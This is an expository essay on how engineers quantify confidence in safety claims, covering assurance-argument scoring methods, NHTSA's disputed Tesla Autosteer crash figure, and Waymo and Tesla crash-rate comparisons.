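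Overly cautious figures can also mislead. Consultants who reviewed 52 documents for ONR found that no method could estimate software reliability accurately enough on its own. They also complained that plants' risk models combine cautious figures for software with best estimates for nearly everything else. This can make software look like the main source of risk when it isn't, which distorts the ranking of weaknesses. ONR's guidance allows best estimates in these models, but the consultants found that analysts had little advice on how to produce them.

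### Stating confidence beside the claim

The other response is to let engineers claim a low failure rate but require them to say how sure they are of it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a risk assessment needs this second number because doubt about a failure rate usually raises the expected rate.

Suppose an assessor thinks that a protection system most likely fails on 3 demands in 1,000, but sees a 10 percent chance that the analysis has missed something and the true rate is 1 in 10. As in the argument-error formula, the chance that the next demand fails is the weighted average of the two:

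0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0127

That is more than four times the most likely value. The possibility that the true rate is lower than the most likely value cannot offset this, because the rate can't fall below zero. If the assessor had also thought the system might be perfect, the average could have dropped by a few thousandths at most.

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the assessor's belief follows a smooth curve, the log-normal distribution, instead of being split between two possible values. On this curve, an estimate is about as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. They keep the most likely failure rate at 0.003 and vary the spread. With little doubt the expected rate is 0.004, and with more doubt it is 0.01. An international standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into levels, and 0.003 is in the middle of level 2, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If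 the assessor is less than about 67 percent confident that the system is at level 2 or better, the expected rate is only good enough for level 1.

The result depends on doubt being lopsided in this way. If an assessor's beliefs were symmetrical on an ordinary scale, extra doubt would not change the average. To see whether real beliefs are lopsided, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system in four stages, the last after a group discussion. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90 percent confident that it was at level 2 or better, yet their expected failure rate was 0.01, at the edge of level 1. The group was small and nobody knew the system's true failure rate, so the experiment shows how experts express doubt but not whether they have the right amount of it.

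One practical conclusion is that assessors should discount their claims, so that if the evidence suggests level 2, they claim level 1. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dropping two levels when the argument rests mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard. They are less hopeful about very strict claims. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, an assessor who has to guarantee no more than 1 failure in 100,000 demands would need more than 99.999 percent confidence in an even lower rate, and they doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed such confidence.

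They also note that testing can quickly remove the worst possibilities. In the example above, a system that failed 1 time in 10 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of handling 50 demands without failing. After 50 successes, the assessor's 10 percent doubt should shrink to less than 0.1 percent, and the expected failure rate should drop from 0.0127 to about 0.0031. This works only if the tests could reveal whatever the assessor is worried about.

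AECL's claim would have been very different if it had included the company's confidence in its diagnosis, since AECL had told the FDA that it could only suspect the switch. Suppose AECL had been 90 percent sure, and the repair made switch faults 100,000 times rarer. There would still have been a 10 percent chance that the repair did nothing about the real cause, so the expected rate of accidents like Hamilton's would have fallen only about tenfold. At 50 percent confidence, it would have roughly halved. The Yakima physicist would probably have looked harder at the machine if AECL had told him that. But AECL would have had to report its confidence honestly, and five months after its letter about the five orders of magnitude, it was still telling Yakima that an overdose was impossible.

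## Twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument

AECL would have had to report its confidence in a single diagnosis. A full safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and whoever decides whether to release the system wants to know how far to trust the top claim. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate this. Analysts score each piece of evidence, and a rule combines the scores into a score for the claim that evidence supports, and so on up to the top claim.

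Graydon and Holloway worried that readers trust such figures too much, but they offered little support for this. Most of their 2016 report is about how the calculations can give absurd results, which is easier to demonstrate.

### How the scores combine

Suppose that an infusion pump has 20 hazards, the top claim is that all of them are under control, and the assessors are 99 percent confident about each one. If the 20 claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is the product of the individual confidences:

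confidence in top claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

For the pump, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 percent. If the claims might depend on each other, the assessors can add up the doubts instead, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

doubt about top claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If each of twenty claims carries a doubt of 1 percent, the doubts add up to 20 percent, so confidence in the top claim is at least 80 percent. This holds however the claims depend on each other, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Multiplying confidences and adding doubts both give low figures for large arguments. With 100 claims at 99 percent, the product is 37 percent, and the doubts add up to 100 percent, which leaves a lower bound of zero.

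A weighted average avoids this. The analyst multiplies each score by a weight for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1, so the result always lies between the lowest score and the highest. But this result is no longer the probability that every claim is true. If the assessors are 99 percent confident that each of 19 pump hazards is under control and 50 percent confident about the last, the equally weighted average is about 97 percent, while the probability that all 20 are under control is at most 50 percent.

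Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some belief undecided. For example, the analyst might put 0.7 on a fault tree analysis being sufficient to support a claim, put 0.1 on its being insufficient, and leave 0.2 undecided. Suppose the corresponding scores for some test results are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The usual rule for combining the two sources multiplies each score for one by each score for the other, discards the contradictory pairs, and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The pairs that favour the claim sum to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The contradictory pairs sum to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. Dividing 0.66 by the remaining 0.81 gives 0.815, which is higher than the score for either source alone.

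A Bayesian network is a diagram of which facts depend on which others. The analyst supplies a probability for each fact under every combination of the facts it depends on, and software works out the rest with Bayes' theorem. The network can show, for example, that a mistake in a specification can spoil both the program and its tests. However, the analyst has to supply a lot of probabilities, since a claim that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight.

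### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway collected every method they could find, mostly through web searches and chains of references. They found twelve, in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages. Their search was not systematic, but it didn't need to be, because they wanted to know whether anyone had shown that any of the methods worked, not to estimate what share did.

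To check that they had understood each method, the reviewers tried to reproduce its published example. They succeeded for ten of the twelve, often with difficulty. The papers on one method left out some of its formulas, so the reviewers had to use its authors' software. Another paper left out its inputs, which they recovered by trial and error. A third had typing errors in its equations, and a fourth included a figure that its authors agreed was wrong. The papers on the other two methods gave no example that anyone could rework.

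They then varied the examples until they got implausible results, keeping the original weights and rules where they could so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the methods. This produced counterexamples for nine methods. They did not understand the claims in the tenth method's example well enough to vary them.

One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, which uses Dempster–Shafer scores but averages them across hazards. In the altered example, a system has 21 hazards. Twenty have formal proofs as evidence, each scoring 0.8, and the last has the score of 0.815 calculated above. With equal weights, the top claim scores 0.80. If somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, that proof would be worthless and its score would drop to 0.05, but the top claim would still score 0.765 and the argument would still pass. If instead all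 the proofs are good but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows, the top claim scores 0.78.

Graydon and Holloway then took the version with the worthless proof and merged 19 of the sound hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the top score fell to 0.079 and that the method would now reject the argument. But 0.079 is a mistake, which comes from dividing by the old number of hazards, 21, instead of the new number, 3. The three remaining scores are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665 and average 0.555. At 0.555 the method would probably still accept the argument, because its rough test is whether the undecided share is small compared with the score, and that share is only about 0.07. A weaker form of the objection still holds, since merging the hazards lowers the score from 0.765 to 0.555.

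Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same problem with simpler numbers. If confidence in one claim is 95 percent and in another is 50 percent, the average is 72.5 percent. If the analyst splits the first claim into ten, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. The original report makes the same point with a method by Yamamoto, which scores claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to +2 ("strongly satisfied"). Nine hazards score 2, and one scores −1 because the responsible engineer thinks it probably isn't under control. The top claim gets 1.85, which is close to "strongly satisfied". Merging the nine hazards that score 2 into one lowers it to 1.25.

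These results depend on equal weights. If a merged hazard kept the combined weight of the hazards it replaced, the score would not change. Graydon and Holloway accept that the weights may be the cause, but every paper that gave weights for hazards used equal ones, and none explained how to choose different weights.

Their counterexample for a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues doesn't depend on averaging. One input is the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete:

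| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 90.0 percent |
| 85 percent (the original example) | 89.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 86.4 percent |

An analyst who is almost certain that the list has gaps would therefore still be 86 percent confident that the system is safe. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lowest input as 0.01 percent, but the original report gives 0.1 percent in both its text and its appendix, which fits the published result.) The three results imply that, in this network, an incomplete list invalidates the argument only about 4 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues called the probabilities for this step "very arbitrary", but a reader could not tell that from the 89 percent at the top of the network.

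The other counterexamples are just as odd. A method by Cyra and Górski multiplies beliefs, so it has the opposite fault to averaging. An analyst who is certain about 4 hazards, has "very high confidence" about 13 and "high confidence" about 3 ends up with "very low confidence" in the system. In the network from a European project called SERENE, two systems get the same safety score although one has about a million times the expected harm. The analyst enters how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, so the score is the same whether the frequent failures are trivial or disastrous. With a checklist method by Nair and colleagues, two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn a top score for their hazard list, because one question is whether information about their competence exists.

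Graydon and Holloway accept that a method that fails on extreme cases might plausibly still beat unaided judgement on ordinary ones, but say it would take experiments to show this. Most of the counterexamples would also fool only someone who looked at just the top figure, because anyone who saw a hazard with a score of 0.05 would ask about it. But people want a single figure partly to avoid reading the whole argument, and a researcher who proposed one of the twelve methods recommended quantification as a way to manage complexity.

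### Evidence that the scores are accurate

Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test whether any of the methods gives accurate results. In one, Cyra and Górski gave 31 master's students five short arguments each, with the parts already scored, and asked them to judge how strongly each conclusion followed. The method's results typically differed from the students' judgments by 0.7 to 1.1 steps on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own judgments differed when they judged the same argument twice.

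The report calls these results encouraging but gives several reasons to discount them. Cyra and Górski used the students' answers to set the method's formulas, and the papers mention no separate data for testing them. The students were few, and safety professionals might judge differently. People in general might also judge such arguments wrongly. That last problem seems the most serious, because the experiment measured agreement with students and not whether any claim was true. Cyra and Górski had argued for their method on the grounds that people handle this kind of reasoning badly.

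The other test was a survey of 21 safety experts, some of whom Nair and colleagues had picked personally and others they had found on LinkedIn. After giving the experts a presentation, they asked whether the approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that people often give researchers the answer they seem to want. The experts also had no data on how accurate the method was, so their opinions were weak evidence of its accuracy.

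The inputs are another weak point. Nobody has records of how often a certain kind of proof or review turns out to be right, like the ones engineers have of valve and pump failures. Most of the papers therefore rely on expert judgement for the scores, and Ayoub and colleagues don't specify how to set them. A reader can't tell whether a score of 0.8 came from years of data or from one engineer's impression.

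Even with good inputs, these methods could take an enormous amount of work. Nair and colleagues' method requires at least 51 elements for each piece of evidence, and a large safety case might cite thousands of pieces. Few of the papers explain how high the final score has to be before a company may release the system, so it's unclear what anyone should do with a result of 80 percent.

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests, and only the comparison with later accidents requires accident records. The other two check whether scores agree across assessors and across arguments, so the lack of accident records does not explain why those tests are missing.

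### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 and released a revised version in March 2026. Their main answer is to calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed other checks. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the evidence is sound and that each claim follows from the ones beneath it. They also search for defeaters and deal with each one, unless they can show that the remaining risk is negligible. For instance, ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

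They have also dropped the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, although they recommended both in earlier work. Under those rules, confidence in the top claim of a large argument is always very low, almost regardless of the argument's content. Barrett and colleagues note that the earlier figures were meant only for comparisons, because their absolute values meant little.

In the new method, the rule depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby work out the result of each rule for three subclaims with scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

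| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may depend on each other in any way | Sum of doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities (here 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.761 |
| They cover separate, equally important circumstances | Average | 0.85 |
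| They cover separate circumstances with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| They overlap completely | Highest score | 0.9 |
| They support the same claim in independent ways | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

For the same scores, the remaining doubt ranges from 45 percent to 0.3 percent, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. Much of this variation is reasonable, because three independent witnesses to one fact should leave less doubt than three steps that must all succeed. But the choice of rule is itself a judgement, and it can matter far more than the scores.

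Judging when to average isn't always easy. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby support the claim that some software is correct with three subclaims: the specification is correct (99 percent), the standard for judging test results is correct (92 percent) and the software passed its tests (97 percent). They average these to get 96 percent. But the averaging rule is for subclaims that cover separate circumstances, and these don't. Multiplying the three figures would give 88 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the subclaims depend on each other, and they then analyse the same example with a Bayesian network.

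The weighted average can also be misread. In another example, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from a second alone and 10 percent from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 percent, which gives a weighted average of 90.5 percent. That is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system copes with whichever situation arises, but the chance that it can cope with all of them is at most 80 percent. A manager who reads "90.5 percent confident that the system is safe" could easily take 90.5 percent to be the chance that it can cope with all of them.

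The product of doubts can also give an odd result, in which two sources of evidence combined yield less confidence than either alone. Suppose assessors are 95 percent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 percent confident from an automated analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the doubt is 5 percent × 10 percent = 0.5 percent, and confidence is 99.5 percent. The independence assumption caused trouble for redundant software, and Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly make it a separate claim with its own score. If the assessors are 90 percent confident in the independence, they multiply 99.5 by 0.9 and get about 89.5 percent.

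But that is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, so adding favourable evidence has reduced confidence. The rule in effect gives no credit to the testing if the two methods are related. Giving it credit would make the figure 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent. The error is on the cautious side, but it's the sort of implausible result Graydon and Holloway were looking for.

### Answers to the counterexamples

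Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, for the system with 21 hazards, no assessor would have judged the claim with the worthless proof to be true. The assessors would have stopped to correct the argument before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that one weak subclaim among many hardly changes the result under their own rules, as under most others, so the protection depends entirely on assessors checking the argument first.

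This works well for a score of 0.05, but less well for a claim that assessors accept with some hesitation. If 19 subclaims have scores of 95 percent and one has 60 percent, the average is still 93 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that scoring helps here because it draws attention to a claim that a true-or-false check would have passed. That seems right, but the useful number is then the 60 percent rather than the average.

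They call the example of splitting one claim into ten contrived, because arguments usually divide in natural places. They add that the split would also change confidence in the pieces. If engineers divided a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each would justify less confidence than the whole. This is true of test campaigns but not of hazards, because anyone who is 95 percent confident that ten hazards are all under control must be at least 95 percent confident about each one.

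Their weighted rule handles this better. If the original claim had half the weight, each of its ten pieces gets a twentieth, and the result stays at 72.5 percent. But somebody still has to choose the weights, which are as unvalidated as the scores.

Their answer on the incomplete hazard list is much stronger, and its figures are far more sensible than the network's. In their method, the completeness of the list is a condition for the whole step, so its score multiplies the confidence in everything else. If confidence in the rest is 90 percent, a score of 85 percent for the list gives 76.5 percent overall, and 99.9 percent gives 89.9 percent. A score of 0.1 percent would give 0.09 percent, though they would have rejected that argument without calculating anything.

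They agree with the criticism of Cyra and Górski's method because its rule resembles the product rule they have dropped. They still use the product for steps that build on each other, as in Barrett and colleagues' safety case for an AI system. They also suggest using it as a supplementary check, since one weak subclaim changes the result sharply, which can show where to look more closely.

### Whether the reply supplies the missing evidence

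Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids most of the published counterexamples, but they don't report any test of its accuracy. Nobody has checked whether different assessors who use it get similar figures, or whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby take it as a good sign that they can derive nearly all their rules from one underlying model. That supports the mathematics, but Graydon and Holloway had said explicitly that they were questioning how engineers apply theories of probability to safety arguments, not the theories themselves.

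The numbers in the new method have a more limited purpose, which is to compare one argument with another, show where confidence is weakest and help engineers decide how much work a less dangerous component needs. Relative figures can be useful even if the absolute ones are wrong, as with the ranking of reactor accidents. But researchers could test this more modest claim too, for example by giving two groups of engineers the same flawed argument, one with scores and one without, and counting the flaws each group finds.

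The new order of work also makes the method depend mostly on the review of logic and defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby report no test of how reliably that review catches bad arguments, so the combined method still has no validated basis. Adding the figures probably does little harm if nobody lets a high figure overrule a reviewer's objection, a rule the Shuttle's managers did not follow.

One of the reply's examples shows how hard it is for an outsider to judge a calculated figure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network to estimate how often a faulty program would pass its tests, allowing for the chance that the "oracle", which decides whether each test result is right, is wrong. In the December 2025 version, the estimate is 33 percent, falling to 13 percent if engineers insist on a specification that is easy to test. They say the input probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that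 the relationships between the values matter more than the values.

But the printed inputs give about 14 percent and 8 percent instead. The published answers can be reproduced exactly if a bad oracle passes a faulty program 86 percent of the time, not the stated 30 percent. The practical advice still holds, because a testable specification still helps. As with the 0.079, a reader can find the mistake because the report includes the inputs. That is an advantage over a verbal judgement, but a decision-maker who received only the final percentages could not find the mistake.

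### What practitioners do

The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred qualitative methods. Some doubted that a number could capture a nuanced assessment, or that quantitative methods gave trustworthy results. According to Barrett and colleagues, only one person was positive about quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

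These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners think, but they have the same weakness as Nair and colleagues' survey. Someone who has never used a method, or seen anyone test it, can't know whether it is accurate. The practitioners might still be right to avoid such a method, since the burden of proof is on those who propose it.

Diemert and colleagues also describe a simpler number, the "Baconian probability", which counts how many defeaters the assessors have resolved out of those they have identified. If they have resolved 8 of 10, they write 8|10 and read it as "8 out of 10", not as a probability of 80 percent. This avoids most of the guesswork, because anyone can see what the count means and check it against the list of defeaters.

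A count of resolved defeaters does not show how much confidence should rise with each one. The unresolved defeaters could all be trivial, or one of them could be fatal. A team that looks for only two problems and resolves both gets a perfect 2|2, while a more thorough team might have 45|50. If managers rewarded high ratios, they would discourage engineers from looking for problems.

Researchers have continued to propose new calculations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses Subjective Logic, which is related to Dempster–Shafer theory and divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It sets out rules for carrying these opinions through an entire argument, so a reader can trace where the final figure came from. It illustrates the rules with a simple example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway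 found inadequate ten years earlier.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes updating the figures while the system is in use, which is a more promising approach. If companies kept their original scores and recorded which claims later failed, researchers could begin to check whether claims with lower confidence scores failed more often.

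## The claim that Tesla's Autosteer cut crashes by 40 percent

Car makers can count crashes and miles, so a safety figure for a car doesn't have to rest on expert opinion. In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published such a figure for Tesla at the end of an investigation into Autopilot, a system that controls the car's speed and steering while the driver watches the road. The investigation followed a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the investigation, identified no defect. It also stated that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

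Tesla had supplied the data. When outsiders finally obtained it, they found that NHTSA had left out many of the miles the cars had driven before they got Autosteer.

### How the figure was calculated and who repeated it

NHTSA counted the crashes in which an airbag went off in 43,781 Teslas and divided by the miles driven. According to its spreadsheet, the cars had 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards they had 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, a rate 39 percent lower.

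The published report had only a chart of the two rates, without the counts readers needed to work out a margin of error. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day. Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. IoT World Today (2017) called the data "a perfect before-and-after comparison" and wrote that installing Autopilot prevents crashes. Tesla had said the previous summer that its data were "unequivocal" about Autopilot's benefits, but now it could cite the government. Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot’s Steering Feature* (2019) calls the finding "an apparent validation" of Autopilot by the regulator.

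A writer for The Drive thinks this one finding ended any momentum towards regulating Autopilot, which is hard to confirm. The figure takes up one short paragraph of NHTSA's report and doesn't appear in the conclusion, which closes the case because investigators had found no trend of defects. There is also no witness like the Yakima physicist, who named the figure that had reassured him about the Therac-25. But reporters had no way to check the number, and it came from the agency whose job is to find defects.

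### Getting the data

The reanalysis is Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The Maryland firm requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. NHTSA promised an answer by mid-April but sent none, so the firm sued in June. In July NHTSA refused the request, saying the data's release would likely cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The court then issued an opinion against NHTSA's position, and the government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

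### How missing miles can turn a rise into a fall

To compare crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, an analyst needs each car's odometer reading at installation. NHTSA asked Tesla for this reading, but the data instead contained the last reading before installation and the first one after it. Often the two were far apart, or one or both were missing. NHTSA still counted these cars' crashes, but it counted only the miles it could assign to before or after installation.

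An invented example shows the effect. A fleet drives 10 million miles before a software update and has 10 crashes, then drives another 10 million miles and has 12. The crash rate has risen by 20 percent. Now suppose that half of the earlier miles are missing from the records, while all the crashes are there:

| | Crashes | Actual miles | Actual rate per million | Recorded miles | Calculated rate per million |
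|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 10 million | 1.0 | 5 million | 2.0 |
| After the update | 12 | 10 million | 1.2 | 10 million | 1.2 |

The calculated rate falls by 40 percent, although every number in the records is correct. In this fleet, losing just over a sixth of the earlier miles would make the rise look like a fall, and the update's apparent benefit grows as more of those miles go missing.

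The Teslas' records had the same problem:

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
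| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

NHTSA seems to have assumed that cars with neither reading came with Autosteer, even though the spreadsheet puts three of these cars' crashes before installation. For cars with only the later reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. Cars with a gap between their readings drove about 59 million miles in that gap, which NHTSA counted in neither period. Altogether, NHTSA counted miles before installation for only 14,639 of the 28,904 cars that had driven without Autosteer.

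For eleven cars, NHTSA even subtracted a reading from zero and got a negative distance. The error was too small to affect the result, but it suggests that nobody checked the spreadsheet closely.

### The cars with complete records

Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings, 13 percent of the total, have complete mileage for both periods. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 per million miles to 1.21, an increase of 59 percent.

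That is weak evidence that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous. With only 32 crashes before and 64 after, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4 percent to about 140 percent, even if the data are unbiased. They are probably biased, because a car wrecked before Autosteer became available could never receive it and is therefore missing from the data. This makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Of the 86 cars that crashed before installation, 83 were back on the road afterwards, which Quality Control Systems Corp. calls remarkable. The firm also found that cars with more miles had fewer crashes, perhaps because a crashed car spends time off the road, and it declined to vouch for the data.

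A rough calculation with more of the cars suggests little change. If half of the 59 million uncounted miles came before installation and half after, the cars with both readings had about 0.72 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.75 after. But the even split is a guess, and depending on how the miles divide, the crash rate for the cars with a gap could have fallen by as much as 77 percent or risen by as much as 61 percent.

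Even a real fall in crashes would not have shown that Autosteer caused it. Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer were also driven without those features. NHTSA could have looked at Teslas of the same age that never got Autopilot, but it had not asked for data on them. Insurance records suggest a more modest benefit. A 2018 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which the reanalysis cites, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

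### The responses

NHTSA had begun to back away from the figure before it released the data, and by May 2018 it was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar only that it was reviewing the work "with interest". The NHTSA investigator and the reviewer did not respond to the firm's invitations to discuss its findings. Tesla did not publicly object to the release of the data. By then it was publishing its own quarterly safety reports, with what it described as a new system for collecting crash data.

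This case supports both sides of the dispute over numbers. As Graydon and Holloway feared, a figure with no sound basis gained an official body's authority, and reporters passed it on to people who could not judge it. But outsiders could refute it, because "almost 40 percent" was specific enough to recalculate and had a spreadsheet behind it. If NHTSA had written only that Autosteer seemed to make Teslas safer, the same data would have embarrassed the agency much less.

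The refutation required a lawsuit and came two years after the headlines. Printing the four totals in the original report would not have prevented the lawsuit or the delay, because the missing miles show up only in the records of individual cars.

### How many miles are enough

Complete records are of limited use if the cars have not driven far enough. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that to show with 95 percent confidence that they were at least that safe, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The same rule applies to failure-free software tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

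That is the best case. If the cars did kill people at about the rate human drivers do, estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are around 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles without an injury could be enough.

The calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them will change. Lorenzo Strigini, who made a similar argument about aircraft software with Littlewood in 1993, accepts that this assumption is usually false. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineering mailing list, he defends the calculation because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from designing and testing the car.

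### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver in several US cities. Its safety figures have a much stronger basis than NHTSA's 40 percent, largely because it publishes its miles. The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo and covers 56.7 million miles. The paper compares Waymo with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most, and raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Human Progress lists some of its results, including 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians.

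By June 2026 Waymo had extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The second figure is based on 3 crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent. The count of 3 could be too low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. But anyone can download the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmark data.

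In an outside check run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving highly automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). The judgements about which crashes would have been reported are subjective, though the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The check was not fully independent, because it used Waymo's own mileage and because Teoh and Kidd had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers.

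The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider region, which includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 percent below the first benchmark and 47 percent below the second. The second is probably unfair to Waymo, which drives in the dense centre and has to report injuries that human drivers often don't. Waymo's cars come out well ahead against both benchmarks, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

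Another criticism is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The results may not apply to freeways, new cities or other companies. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, though Waymo had only two crashes there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with Waymo's studies, but this method can't show how often the cars crash.

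Waymo does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. It has driven almost 275 million miles, but it considers this too few for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's minimum also applies only if nobody dies and the cars stay the same, but Waymo has changed its software and hardware over those miles.

### What Tesla publishes in 2026

Tesla's current claim is much larger than 40 percent. Electrek reports that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that still needs a human to watch the road. The page lists one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which makes Tesla's system look eight times safer.

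Much of that difference may come from the cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and points out that the cars counted in the US figure average more than 12 years old. Newer cars have better safety equipment. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's own figure for cars driven manually with active safety features on, which is one major collision about every 2.2 million miles. Against that baseline, Full Self-Driving is 2.4 times safer, rather than eight times.

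Even 2.4 may be too high, because drivers choose when to use the system and can take over when it makes a mistake. The Next Web notes that the 5.3-million-mile figure comes from supervised driving, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Tesla acknowledges that differences in how people report crashes could make the US average too high or too low.

Thai (2026) reports that Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions in Europe than with manual driving, over 65 million kilometres and again by its own method. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence from Europe, also cites 793,000 miles of engineering tests without a collision caused by the system. From that record alone, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one such collision per 264,000 miles. By Tesla's figures, the average US driver goes more than twice as far between major collisions.

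Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing about four times as often as human drivers, by Tesla's own measure of human driving. This comparison has the usual flaw that people don't report many of their minor crashes. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In 2026 Senator Markey's office wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, including a claim of "85% less crashes" that relied on a revised method.

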